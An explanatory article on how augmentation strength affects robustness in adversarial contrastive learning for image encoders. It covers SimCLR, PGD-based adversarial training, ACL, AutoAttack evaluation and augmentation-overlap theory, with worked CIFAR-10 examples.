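# Data augmentation strength in adversarial contrastive learning

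## What do contrastive learning and adversarial training each do with an image?

Contrastive learning trains an image encoder without labels. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation. A good encoder gives similar numbers to pictures of similar things, so even a very simple classifier that uses those numbers can tell birds from lorries. Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on images with small changes designed to cause errors (adversarial perturbations), until most such changes no longer work. Adversarial contrastive learning combines the two methods to train a robust encoder without labels.

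Both techniques change the training images. Contrastive learning changes them heavily and at random, with colour shifts and with crops that may keep only a tenth of the picture. Such random changes, meant to leave the content recognisable, are called augmentation. Adversarial training changes each pixel value very little, usually by no more than 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, but picks the change that most increases the model's error. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, found that when the two are combined, the heavy augmentation on which contrastive learning depends lowers the robustness of the resulting encoder. Following one picture through each procedure helps show where they might conflict. The example here is a bird from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

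### The bird in contrastive learning

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the usual starting point. SimCLR first augments the bird image twice, independently, to produce two views that form a positive pair. One view might show the head, enlarged and in greyscale, and the other the whole body, mirrored, with a bluish cast.

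Both views then pass through the same encoder, which gives a representation for each. A second, much smaller network, the projection head, maps each representation to another vector, and the loss compares those vectors. After training, researchers discard the projection head and keep the encoder, but Chen and colleagues found that training with the head makes the encoder's representations substantially better.

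The loss is InfoNCE (SimCLR's own name for its version is NT-Xent). Write z for the projection of one view, z⁺ for the projection of the bird's other view, and z₁⁻, z₂⁻ and so on for the projections of views of other images, the negatives. Then

$$\ell_{\text{NCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_m \exp(\text{sim}(z, z_m^-)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Chen and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results with τ = 0.5.

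Suppose the two bird views have a similarity of 0.8, and the only two negatives are a cat at 0.3 and a lorry at −0.1. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.6, 0.6 and −0.2. The exponentials of these are about 4.95, 1.82 and 0.82, and their sum is 7.59. The positive's share is 4.95/7.59, or 0.65, and the loss is −log 0.65, about 0.43. If the encoder gave all three the same similarity, the positive's share would be one third and the loss would be 1.10. In practice, training lowers the loss both by drawing the two bird views together and by pushing the cat and the lorry away.

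Real batches have many more negatives. With 512 images, there are 1,024 views, and each view has one positive and 1,022 negatives. SimCLR also counts each positive pair twice, once from each view, which is why *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) writes its loss as the average of two InfoNCE terms per image. Since CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, roughly a hundred of a bird image's negatives will also show birds, and the loss pushes them away like all the others. Birds still end up near one another, which theorists attribute to augmentation overlap, where heavily altered views of two different birds look alike.

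### The bird in adversarial training

Supervised adversarial training starts from the same photograph plus its label, "bird". The standard formulation is that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It begins with a threat model, an exact statement of what the attacker may do. For CIFAR-10 the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to ε = 8 out of 255, in either direction, and nothing else. Call the set of permitted changes S. The training objective is then

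$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for the image, y for its label and L for the ordinary classification loss. The inner maximum is the attack: find the permitted change δ that makes the network do worst on this bird. The outer minimum is training: adjust the weights so that even this worst case comes out right. If the inner loss were near zero for every image, no permitted change could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used to find it.

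Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite the name climbs the loss here:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The attack starts at a random point within the permitted range. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign for each colour value, and moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. The attack repeats the gradient step and projection from the new point.

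Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2. For example, the attacker may move a red value of 120 in the bird's wing anywhere between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient is positive at each step, the first five steps take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, where it stays after the seventh. The attack adjusts all 3,072 colour values of the image at once, raising some and lowering others. The result still looks like the same bird to a person. Training then updates the weights on this perturbed image with the label "bird", and the next time the image comes round, the attack starts again against the changed network.

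Adversarial training takes the gradient at the perturbed image, as if the attack had not itself depended on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses and exact maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks, and rely on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unperturbed test images and 45.8% under a 20-step version of the attack. The same wide architecture reached 95.2% on unperturbed images when they trained it without any attack, so adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy.

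Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) made that trade-off explicit in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into natural error (images the network gets wrong even without an attack) and boundary error (images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change moves them across). Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each. In the form given in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the TRADES loss is the label loss on the clean image plus β times the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions, which measures how far the attack shifts them. TRADES appears again below as a fine-tuning loss.

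### Two recipes for augmentation

Supervised adversarial training also uses augmentation, but a mild kind. The table compares its default recipe with the one that adversarial contrastive methods adopted from SimCLR, with the settings Luo and colleagues give for CIFAR-10.

| Operation | Supervised adversarial training | Contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Pad the border, then cut out a window of the original size | Cut out a region with 10% to 100% of the area, then resize it to 32 by 32 |
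| Flip | Mirror left to right half the time | The same |
| Colour | None | In 80% of cases, change brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 40% each, and hue by up to a tenth of the colour circle |
| Greyscale | None | In 20% of cases |

The difference is larger than it looks in the table. A padded crop shifts the bird a few pixels to one side. At its smallest, a resized crop keeps a patch of about 10 by 10 pixels and enlarges it to fill the frame. That patch can easily contain only sky, which colour jitter may then recolour.

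Luo and colleagues put the contrastive recipe on a scale of augmentation strength, s. At s = 1 it is the full right-hand column. At s = 0 only the flip remains. In between, the colour ranges, the probabilities of jitter and greyscale, and the share of the picture that a crop may remove all shrink in proportion. The supervised recipe is not itself a point on this scale, because padding and cropping is a different operation from cropping and resizing, but in its effect on the picture it belongs near the bottom. (Chen and colleagues also speak of a colour strength, and used 0.5 for CIFAR-10. That is a separate scale, on which 0.5 gives the colour ranges in the table.)

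Contrastive learning also depends more on augmentation than supervised training does. It has no labels, and its entire task is to recognise that two altered views come from the same photograph. In supervised training, the model learns from a label for each picture, and augmentation only adds variety.

### Putting the two together

Without a label, the attack can't maximize a classification loss, but it can maximize the contrastive loss instead. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) bases its method, ACL, on this substitution. PGD perturbs the two views of the bird to make the encoder's representations of them as dissimilar as possible, and training then pulls the representations of the perturbed views back together.

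ACL augments the bird image twice, as SimCLR does, then runs five PGD steps on the augmented views. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards Robust Foundation Models* explains that each step moves both views along the sign of the gradient of their shared loss, and the projection keeps each within ε of its own starting point. The attack doesn't need the label "bird". It also perturbs the other images in the batch, so the negatives are perturbed too. In the earlier example, an attack that cut the similarity of the two bird views from 0.8 to 0.4 and raised the cat's from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the loss from 0.43 to 0.95.

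The full objective adds the ordinary contrastive loss to the adversarial one:

$$\ell_{\text{ACL}} = \ell_{\text{NCE}}(x, x^+; g_c) + \alpha \max_{\delta, \delta^+ \in S} \ell_{\text{NCE}}(x + \delta, x^+ + \delta^+; g_a)$$

Here x and x⁺ are the two augmented views, and α (which is not the PGD step size) is 1 by default. The formula omits the negatives for brevity. The encoders g_c, for clean images, and g_a, for adversarial images, are the same network except for one difference, which the next paragraphs explain.

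Jiang and colleagues chose this objective from three variants. "Adversarial-to-adversarial" perturbs both views and drops the clean term. "Adversarial-to-standard" perturbs one view and matches it to the other, unperturbed view. "Dual stream" is the formula above, with a clean pair and a perturbed pair. They pre-trained a classifier with each variant, then adversarially trained the whole classifier with labels. Without pre-training, the classifier reached 79.90% accuracy on clean images and 49.36% under a PGD attack. Adversarial-to-adversarial pre-training raised accuracy under attack to 50.12% but lowered clean accuracy to 78.68%, which Jiang and colleagues took as a sign that matching only worst cases is too harsh a task and degrades the features. Adversarial-to-standard gave 80.82% and 52.11%, and dual stream was best on both counts with 82.19% and 52.82%. Later work calls the dual-stream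 version ACL.

g_c and g_a differ only in batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch. This works if the images in the batch are of one kind, but clean and perturbed images produce noticeably different signals, even when a person can hardly tell them apart. If a channel averages 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones, a joint mean of 1 is wrong for both. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) had already solved this problem for supervised training by giving adversarial images their own normalisation layers and sharing all other weights. On the large network they tested, this added about 0.5% more parameters. They wanted accuracy on clean images, so they discarded the adversarial layers after training, whereas Jiang and colleagues keep them because they want robustness.

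ACL's performance depends heavily on keeping separate normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images. When the dual-stream version used one set for both, its accuracy fell from 82.19% to 73.15% on clean images and from 52.82% to 40.10% under attack. Jiang and colleagues also froze a trained ACL encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its output on clean images. With the clean normalisation layers, the classifier scored 91.02% on clean images and 0.20% under attack. With the adversarial layers, it scored 79.76% and 30.31%. The convolutional weights were identical in both cases, so an adversarially trained network can still have almost no robustness if it runs with the clean normalisation layers.

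This pipeline augments the image first and then attacks it. The attack's ±8 limit is measured from the cropped and recoloured view, not from the original photograph of the bird. Any stability the encoder gains is therefore around pictures like the enlarged patch of sky, but the test images are not augmented.

### How researchers measure the result

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and a weak attack overestimates it. Papers in this area mostly use two attacks, PGD-20 and AutoAttack. PGD-20 is the attack described above with 20 steps. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), runs four different attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail.

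Croce and Hein found two weaknesses in plain PGD. Its fixed step size is rarely the right one. And when a network is extremely confident in the right answer, the gradient of its classification loss can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to move in. Dividing such a network's outputs by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions, and its apparent robustness then falls.

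Two of AutoAttack's four parts are improved forms of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One maximizes the usual loss, and the other maximizes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs. The third part, FAB, also uses gradients but has a different design. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times. When Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published classifiers, all but two had a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten points. The difference is smaller for ACL, for which Luo and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 40.44% under PGD-20 and 37.62% under AutoAttack.

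An encoder also needs a classifier before it has any accuracy to measure, and there are three usual ways to supply one:

- Standard linear fine-tuning freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on its output, using clean labelled images.
- Adversarial linear fine-tuning also freezes the encoder, but trains the linear classifier on perturbed images.
- Adversarial full fine-tuning retrains encoder and classifier together on perturbed, labelled images. Both Jiang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues use the TRADES loss for this, for 25 epochs (passes through the training set).

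The choice considerably affects the AutoAttack figures that Luo and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. RoCL is another adversarial contrastive method from 2020. The last row is for an encoder from ordinary supervised adversarial training.

| Encoder from | Standard linear | Adversarial linear | Adversarial full |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 26.12% | 29.69% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 40.91% | 49.46% |
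| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23% | 47.00% | 48.96% |

With standard linear fine-tuning, the best encoder scores 20 points higher than the worst, and ACL scores almost 9 points lower than supervised training. With full fine-tuning, the gap between best and worst is less than 5 points, and ACL does slightly better than supervised training.

The reason is that the protocols train different numbers of weights. The encoder in these experiments is usually a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, while a linear classifier for ten classes has about 5,000. If the frozen encoder is fragile and the classifier trains only on clean images, those 5,000 weights can do little to repair it, so the robustness in the first column has to come almost entirely from pre-training. Full fine-tuning puts all 11 million weights through supervised adversarial training, with labels, so an encoder that starts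 out poor can catch up. When Jiang and colleagues tracked robust accuracy during full fine-tuning, the network that started from ACL reached 47.38% after one epoch, and the one that started from random weights took 74 epochs longer to reach the same figure.

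## Why does contrastive learning need strong augmentation?

Chen and colleagues chose SimCLR's heavy augmentation recipe by testing augmentations singly and in pairs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied the augmentation under test to only one of the two views, then evaluated the encoder with standard linear fine-tuning. Random cropping alone gave 33.1% accuracy and colour distortion alone gave 18.8%, but cropping followed by colour distortion gave 56.3%. The next best pair, cropping with an edge filter, reached about 46%. Adding rotation to cropping lowered accuracy to 30.2%.

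With a single augmentation, the encoder could still pick out the positive pairs almost perfectly, but it did so by using a shortcut. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colour histograms, and these are enough to tell most photographs apart. An encoder can therefore solve the training task using colour alone, without learning anything about the objects shown. Google Research's *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR* (2020) explains that combining transformations prevents this kind of trivial agreement. Colour distortion changes a view's colours, so the encoder has to find something else that the views share, such as shape. Cropping is needed too, because without it both views keep the same layout and the encoder can match outlines position by position.

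The strength of the distortion matters too. When Chen and colleagues raised it from one eighth of the default to the full default, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%.

### How matching views can group a class

Blocking shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. The contrastive loss rewards an encoder for telling each image from all the others, which doesn't require grouping images by class. In *Chaos is a Ladder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that an encoder can be invariant to augmentation and minimise the InfoNCE loss, yet be nearly useless for classification. This happens if it gives all views of an image the same representation but spreads the images evenly over the representation space without regard to class. A classifier trained on these representations does hardly better than guessing, which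 on CIFAR-10 means 10% accuracy.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) found something similar with real encoders in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, which extends the 2022 paper. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with many augmentation settings. In most cases the InfoNCE loss ended between 4.8 and 5.0, but the accuracy of a linear classifier ranged from 40% to 80%.

Earlier theories avoided the problem by making the strong assumption that two views of one image are statistically independent given its class. Under this assumption, a second view of a bird could equally have come from any other bird, so matching views is almost the same as matching labels. But two views of the same photograph have more in common than their class. Using similarities from a SimCLR encoder, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the two views occur together 3.8 times as often as independence would imply.

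Wang and colleagues replace the independence assumption with augmentation overlap. Wheel crops from photographs of two different cars may look so alike that a person can't tell which car either came from, and the encoder will give them nearly the same representation. Training also pulls each crop's representation towards those of other views of the same car, so the two cars' representations move closer together even though no label in the training data identifies both as cars.

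The theory describes these coincidences with an augmentation graph. Each training image is a point, and a link joins two images if some augmentation of one gives exactly the same picture as some augmentation of the other. A class is connected if a chain of links leads from any of its images to any other. For example, if one bird image shares a view of feathers with a second, and the second shares a view of a beak with a third, training draws all three together even if the first and third share no view.

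### Four images at three strengths

Take two birds and two lorries. Both birds have brown feathers, both lorries have black wheels, and bird 2 and lorry 1 stand against the same blue sky. The only augmentation is cropping. The links at three strengths are:

```
Weak        bird 1       bird 2       lorry 1       lorry 2
Medium      bird 1 ----- bird 2       lorry 1 ----- lorry 2
Excessive   bird 1 ----- bird 2 ----- lorry 1 ----- lorry 2
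```

With weak augmentation, each crop keeps nearly the whole picture, so no view of one image matches a view of another. Suppose the encoder maps views of four images, two birds and two lorries, to points on a circle. The loss is lowest when all views of an image land on the same point and the four points are evenly spaced, like the corners of a square. This allows three arrangements, depending on which image is opposite bird 1. A straight line can separate birds from lorries if that image is a lorry, but not if it is bird 2. All three arrangements have the same loss, so minimizing it does not favor the ones that separate birds from lorries.

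With medium augmentation, a crop may show only feathers or only a wheel. Bird 1 and bird 2 can both produce the same patch of brown feathers, and the encoder must give that patch a single representation. If all views of each bird share a point on the circle, both birds must therefore be at the same point. By the same reasoning, the wheel puts the lorries at one point. The loss is lowest when these two points are on opposite sides of the circle, so a straight line always separates the classes.

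When augmentation is excessive, a crop may be so small that it shows only sky, which bird 2 and lorry 1 have in common. Perfect matching would map all four images to the same point, and a classifier would be right half the time. In practice, the loss also pushes negatives apart, which prevents a complete collapse, but every sky crop still pulls the representation of a bird towards that of a lorry.

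### The bound

Zhang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a bound on classification loss. They make three assumptions:

- Two views of the same image belong to different classes with probability at most q.
- The images of each class form a connected graph, with chains of at most D links.
- Training brings the representations of any two views of an image to within a distance η of each other.

(The paper writes α and ε for q and η, but those letters already have other meanings above.) With M negatives, the result is

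$$\bar{L}_{\text{con}} - \left(2 + \tfrac{D\eta}{2}\right)D\eta - 4\sqrt{q} - \tfrac{e}{\sqrt{M}} \;\le\; \bar{L}_{\text{class}} \;\le\; \bar{L}_{\text{con}} + 2D\eta + 4\sqrt{q} + \tfrac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Here L̄_con is the InfoNCE loss, L̄_class is the loss of a simple classifier that compares each representation with the average representation of each class, and e ≈ 2.718. To put the two losses on the same scale, both use a mean in the denominator instead of the usual sum. The classification loss is close to the contrastive loss if the chains are short, the views match closely, augmentation rarely changes the class and there are many negatives. If η and q are zero and the number of negatives grows without limit, the two losses become equal.

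The term Dη arises because, if neighbouring views are at most η apart, the two ends of a chain of D links are at most Dη apart. Without the assumption that classes are connected, the spread of each class's representations replaces Dη. This spread can be large even when the loss is at its minimum, as with the encoder that scattered birds among lorries.

Stronger augmentation creates more links, which shortens the chains and lowers D. Past some point, it also produces views that could belong to either class, which raises q.

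The bound is a weak guarantee. With 1,022 negatives, chains of two links, η = 0.1 and a 1% chance that augmentation changes the class, the three terms on the right are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.09, which sum to 0.89. With ten classes, L̄_class is 0 for a classifier that can't tell the classes apart and about −0.93 for perfectly grouped ones. Even with a nearly perfect contrastive loss, the bound would hardly rule out a classifier that guesses. It is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting accuracy.

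HaoChen, Wei and colleagues introduced the augmentation graph in a 2021 paper on the spectral contrastive loss. In their version, the points are augmented views, and two views are linked more strongly the more likely they are to come from the same image. They show that the classification error is at most a constant times the rate at which augmentation changes the class, divided by the square of a number that measures how hard it is to cut the graph into nearly separate pieces. This leads to much the same conclusion, that few links should cross between classes and the views within each class should be well connected. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ratio becomes zero over zero when no images overlap, so it can't describe the weak case in the example above.

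### Tests of the theory

Zhang and colleagues first tested an artificial problem whose whole graph they could draw. They scattered 5,000 training points over two patches of a sphere, one around each pole, and treated each patch as a class. Augmentation moved each point by a random amount that depended on a strength r. At r = 0, every point was isolated. Linear accuracy was highest at r = 0.5, where any two points in a class were connected by at most two links and no link joined the two classes. At a higher strength, the classes became connected and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level.

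In the CIFAR-10 experiments, random resized crops were the only augmentation. If each crop keeps between a fraction a and a fraction b of the image's area, the augmentation strength is r = (1 − a) + (1 − b).

| Area kept | r | Linear accuracy | Links between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | 0.01 | 25% | Most images have none |
| 8% to 100% | 0.92 | 75% | 96.4% are within a class |
| 1% to 3% | 1.96 | 29% | 87.6% are between classes |

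At the highest strength, a view contains only 10 to 30 of the original 1,024 pixels. With ten classes of equal size, linking images at random would put about 90% of the links between classes, so at 87.6% these crops carry almost no information about class. The crops in the standard contrastive recipe keep 10% to 100% of the picture, which is r = 0.9 on this scale. For ordinary contrastive learning, the standard crop is therefore close to the best setting in the table and far from the excessive one.

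Exact matches between real photographs are too hard to search for, so Zhang and colleagues approximated the links. They augmented each image 20 times, passed the views through a pretrained encoder, and linked two images if their most similar views were close enough in the encoder's representation. The links in the table therefore depend partly on how the encoder represents the views, as well as on what the crops have in common.

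Wang and colleagues also measured overlap without labels. Their average confusion ratio is the share of augmented views whose nearest neighbour, in the encoder's representation, comes from a different image. On CIFAR-10, the ratio before training kept rising as the crops became stronger, while accuracy rose and then fell. The ratio did not fall with accuracy because it also counts confusion between classes. With very weak crops, the task was too easy to teach the encoder much, and the ratio started low and quickly fell to zero during training. With suitable crops, it started high and fell gradually.

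They therefore compare the confusion before and after training, dividing one minus the final ratio by one minus the initial ratio. The score is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 if training reduces confusion from 80% to 10%, but only 1.05 if it reduces confusion from 5% to zero. A refined version in Zhang and colleagues' later work had a correlation of 0.954 with linear accuracy across 33 settings of crop, colour and combined augmentation on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that strong augmentation helps when the encoder can resolve the confusion it creates. It is weaker evidence for the graph itself, since a score based on the encoder's representations could also follow accuracy for other reasons. The tests also come from the group that proposed the theory.

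### Do the architecture and training matter more?

The main objection to overlap theory comes from Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. They argue that no theory can explain contrastive learning from the augmentations and the loss value alone. In their experiments, different network architectures and training algorithms reached similar contrastive losses with the same augmentations but performed very differently on classification. They also show that guarantees that ignore the network can be true but too weak to be informative about accuracy.

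In the weak case of the toy example, there are no links, so the loss doesn't favour the useful arrangements, but the network might. A convolutional network tends to give similar representations to pictures with similar textures and shapes, so it may start with the two birds close together, and training may never move them far apart. If real photographs seldom share an exact view, this tendency could account for much of what overlap theory attributes to links.

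Overlap theorists accept part of this. Their strongest guarantee holds only for the encoder that minimizes the loss, so Wang and colleagues infer that the course of training matters too. But they deny that built-in tendencies are enough. Before any training, a convolutional network already handles small shifts of an image consistently, yet it doesn't separate the classes. The crop experiment also supports them, because changing only the crops took accuracy from 25% to 75% and back down to 29%.

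The two positions are compatible. Augmentation determines how similar the views of different images become, and the network determines how similar they must be for it to treat them as the same. The theory's exact links are then an idealization of near-matches. The objection does show that accuracy can't be predicted from the augmentation alone, because it also depends on the network.

### Why adversarial perturbations can't do the same job

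The attack in adversarial contrastive learning already alters every image, but its perturbations are far too small to create the overlap that strong augmentation provides. Each of an image's 3,072 colour values can move by at most 8, so two perturbed images can coincide only if the originals differ by no more than 16 in every value. Suppose the sky behind one bird has a blue value of 200 at some pixel, and the sky behind another has 120 at the same pixel. The attack can bring these to 192 and 128, which are still 64 apart, and one such pixel is enough to keep the images from coinciding. Two different photographs of birds will normally differ by more than 16 at many pixels. Apart from near-duplicates, perturbation alone therefore leaves every image isolated, as in the top row of the diagram. It doesn't join images of different classes either. Luo and colleagues cite measurements that put the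 closest of them more than 16/255 apart.

A crop doesn't have this limit. Enlarging a patch of feathers to fill the frame can change a pixel from sky blue to dark brown, a change of well over 100, and the result still shows part of a bird. Larger perturbations wouldn't help, because random noise strong enough to make two photographs coincide would also make them unrecognisable. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason contrastive methods use crops and colour changes instead of Gaussian noise. The noise strength needed to connect a class also grows with the number of values in an image, which makes noise even less suitable for pictures.

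When two images share a crop, the encoder has to give that crop a single representation however long it trains, because the input is the same in both cases. An attack can also make a fragile encoder give a bird the same representation as some other image, but those two inputs still differ, and adversarial training teaches the encoder to tell them apart.

Without labels, only overlap between augmented views and the network's inductive biases can lead an encoder to give different images of birds similar representations. Weak augmentation produces less overlap, so it lowers the standard accuracy of contrastive encoders. Luo and colleagues found that this remains true when adversarial training is added.

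## What do experiments show about augmentation strength and robustness?

For non-adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues cite a standard accuracy of 92.58% with self-supervision and 93.02% with supervision, a gap of 0.44 points. With adversarial training and standard linear fine-tuning, the gap in robust accuracy between ACL and its supervised counterpart is 8.6 points.

Part of this contrast comes from the scale, since two methods that are both above 90% can't be far apart. The self-supervised network makes about 6% more errors than the supervised one in ordinary training and 16% more under attack. That is still a clear difference, and Luo and colleagues set out to find its cause.

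The gap varies by dataset. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and STL-10, where most training images are unlabeled. "Share kept" is robust accuracy divided by standard accuracy, which is the fraction of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack.

| Dataset | Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
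| CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 84.35% | 46.23% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACL | 79.32% | 37.62% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised | 58.98% | 23.27% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACL | 45.34% | 15.68% | 35% |
| STL-10 | Supervised | 49.38% | 29.21% | 59% |
| STL-10 | ACL | 71.21% | 33.24% | 47% |

On STL-10, ACL is more robust than supervised training because it can learn from the unlabelled images, which supervised training can't use. But on all three datasets, ACL keeps a smaller share of its correct answers under attack. On STL-10, this could be because ACL also gets many difficult images right, and those are easy to attack. That explanation doesn't work for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where ACL gets fewer images right and still loses a larger share of them. If ACL kept 55% of its correct answers on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy would be about 43.5%, so roughly two thirds of the gap in robust accuracy there comes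 from losing more correct answers under attack and one third from lower standard accuracy.

### Varying the strength

Missing labels could explain the gap as well as strong augmentation could. To test augmentation on its own, Luo and colleagues varied the strength s. Their published code defines the recipe at each strength, T(s), as follows:

| Setting | Formula | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
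| Share of the area a crop keeps | 1 − 0.9s to 1 | 100% | 55% to 100% | 10% to 100% |
| Change in brightness, contrast and saturation | up to 0.4s | None | Up to 20% | Up to 40% |
| Change in hue, as a share of the colour circle | up to 0.1s | None | Up to 5% | Up to 10% |
| Chance of any such colour change | 0.8s | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of greyscale | 0.2s | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of a horizontal flip | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

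Halving s weakens some of these operations more than others. The smallest possible crop grows from about 10 by 10 pixels to about 24 by 24, so a view of the bird can no longer contain only sky. Colour changes become half as large and half as frequent, so the average change falls to a quarter. The share of views that keep their original colours rises from 16% at s = 1 to 54% at s = 0.5, and the share of positive pairs in which both views keep them rises from under 3% to 29%. In those pairs, the encoder can match the views by their colour histograms, the shortcut that colour distortion is meant to block.

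Luo and colleagues trained ACL with a ResNet-18 encoder on CIFAR-10 several times, each time with a different value of s held constant throughout training. They then evaluated each encoder with standard linear fine-tuning and AutoAttack.

Luo and colleagues found that reducing augmentation strength from s = 1 to s = 0.5 raised robust accuracy from 37.62% to 41.79%. Standard accuracy fell as augmentation became weaker, and they judged s = 0.5 to be roughly the best compromise. Weakening augmentation much further hurt robustness. They describe both extremes as harmful, but they plot the results at the weak end without giving the values.

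The encoder classified fewer images correctly at s = 0.5 than at full strength, so the gain in robust accuracy must come from a larger share of correct predictions staying correct under attack. That share was 47% at full strength. It must have been at least 53% at half strength, since standard accuracy there was below 79.32%. The loss in robust accuracy at the weakest augmentation strengths probably has a different cause. With too little augmentation overlap, the encoder separates the classes poorly, and an image misclassified without an attack can't count as robust.

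Luo and colleagues also tracked robustness during training. Strong and weak augmentation both fell short, and medium strength gave only a limited improvement. Under PGD-20, the robust accuracy of ACL with full-strength augmentation rose throughout training, while that of supervised adversarial training dropped markedly in the later part. ACL's shortfall is therefore not due to robust overfitting. It is less clear whether longer training would help, because these runs used a cosine learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the updates towards the end, and smaller updates often improve accuracy.

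This is good evidence that augmentation strength affects robustness in ACL, because the network, data and loss stayed the same. But the best fixed strength closes only 4.2 points of the 8.6-point gap. To address the remaining 4.4 points, Luo and colleagues lowered the strength during training instead of fixing it. The result matters most for frozen encoders, because adversarial full fine-tuning already closes the gap at full strength.

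### Cropping or colour?

T(s) weakens cropping, colour jitter and greyscale together. Luo and colleagues did not test these augmentations separately, so their sweep can't show which one lowers robustness. Two other groups each varied one of the three, but not in ACL.

Colour comes from a DeepMind study, in which Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, introduced a method called BYORL. It is self-supervised adversarial training, but it isn't contrastive. It builds on BYOL, which uses positive pairs and no negatives. BYOL keeps two copies of the encoder and projection head. The online network learns by gradient descent, and the target network follows it slowly: at the start of training, each update moves its weights 0.4% of the way towards the online network's. One view of the bird goes through each network, and a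 small extra network learns to predict the target's output from the online network's. The loss is

$$\ell = 2 - 2\cos(p, z')$$

where p is the prediction and z′ is the target network's output for the other view.

BYORL attacks the view that enters the online network and leaves the other view clean. If the cosine similarity between the prediction and the clean target is 0.9, the loss is 0.2. An attack that lowers the cosine to 0.5 raises the loss to 1.0, and training then brings the prediction for the perturbed view back towards the target. The two views then swap places and the procedure repeats. Gowal and colleagues also considered directly matching the online network's outputs for the clean and perturbed images, but found that this made collapse more likely, because an encoder can become perfectly robust by giving every image the same useless representation.

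BYORL uses the same kind of augmentation as SimCLR. In one experiment, Gowal and colleagues varied only the strength of the colour distortion. Standard and robust accuracy were both fairly stable for strengths between 0.1 and 0.5. They used 0.5 in all their other experiments, although 0.3 would have been better by 0.34 points. The strengths are on the colour scale of Chen and colleagues, so 0.1 corresponds to the colour ranges of T(0.2), a fifth of their usual size.

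Even the 0.34-point difference may be due to chance, because Gowal and colleagues report 43.24% robust accuracy for their standard network in one comparison and 43.64% in another, with what appear to be identical settings. Two years before Luo and colleagues, they suggested that a task built on matching augmented views may need to change for the harder attacks. They pointed to weaker colour augmentation as a possible improvement, though their own results support that idea only slightly.

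The evidence on cropping comes from Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained an adversarial version of SimCLR with fixed-size patches instead of the usual random crops, and varied the patch size. Larger patches made the encoder more robust but lowered its standard accuracy. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they lowered s, whereas Ghofrani and Jamshidi's variants differed in the scale and shape of the crop.

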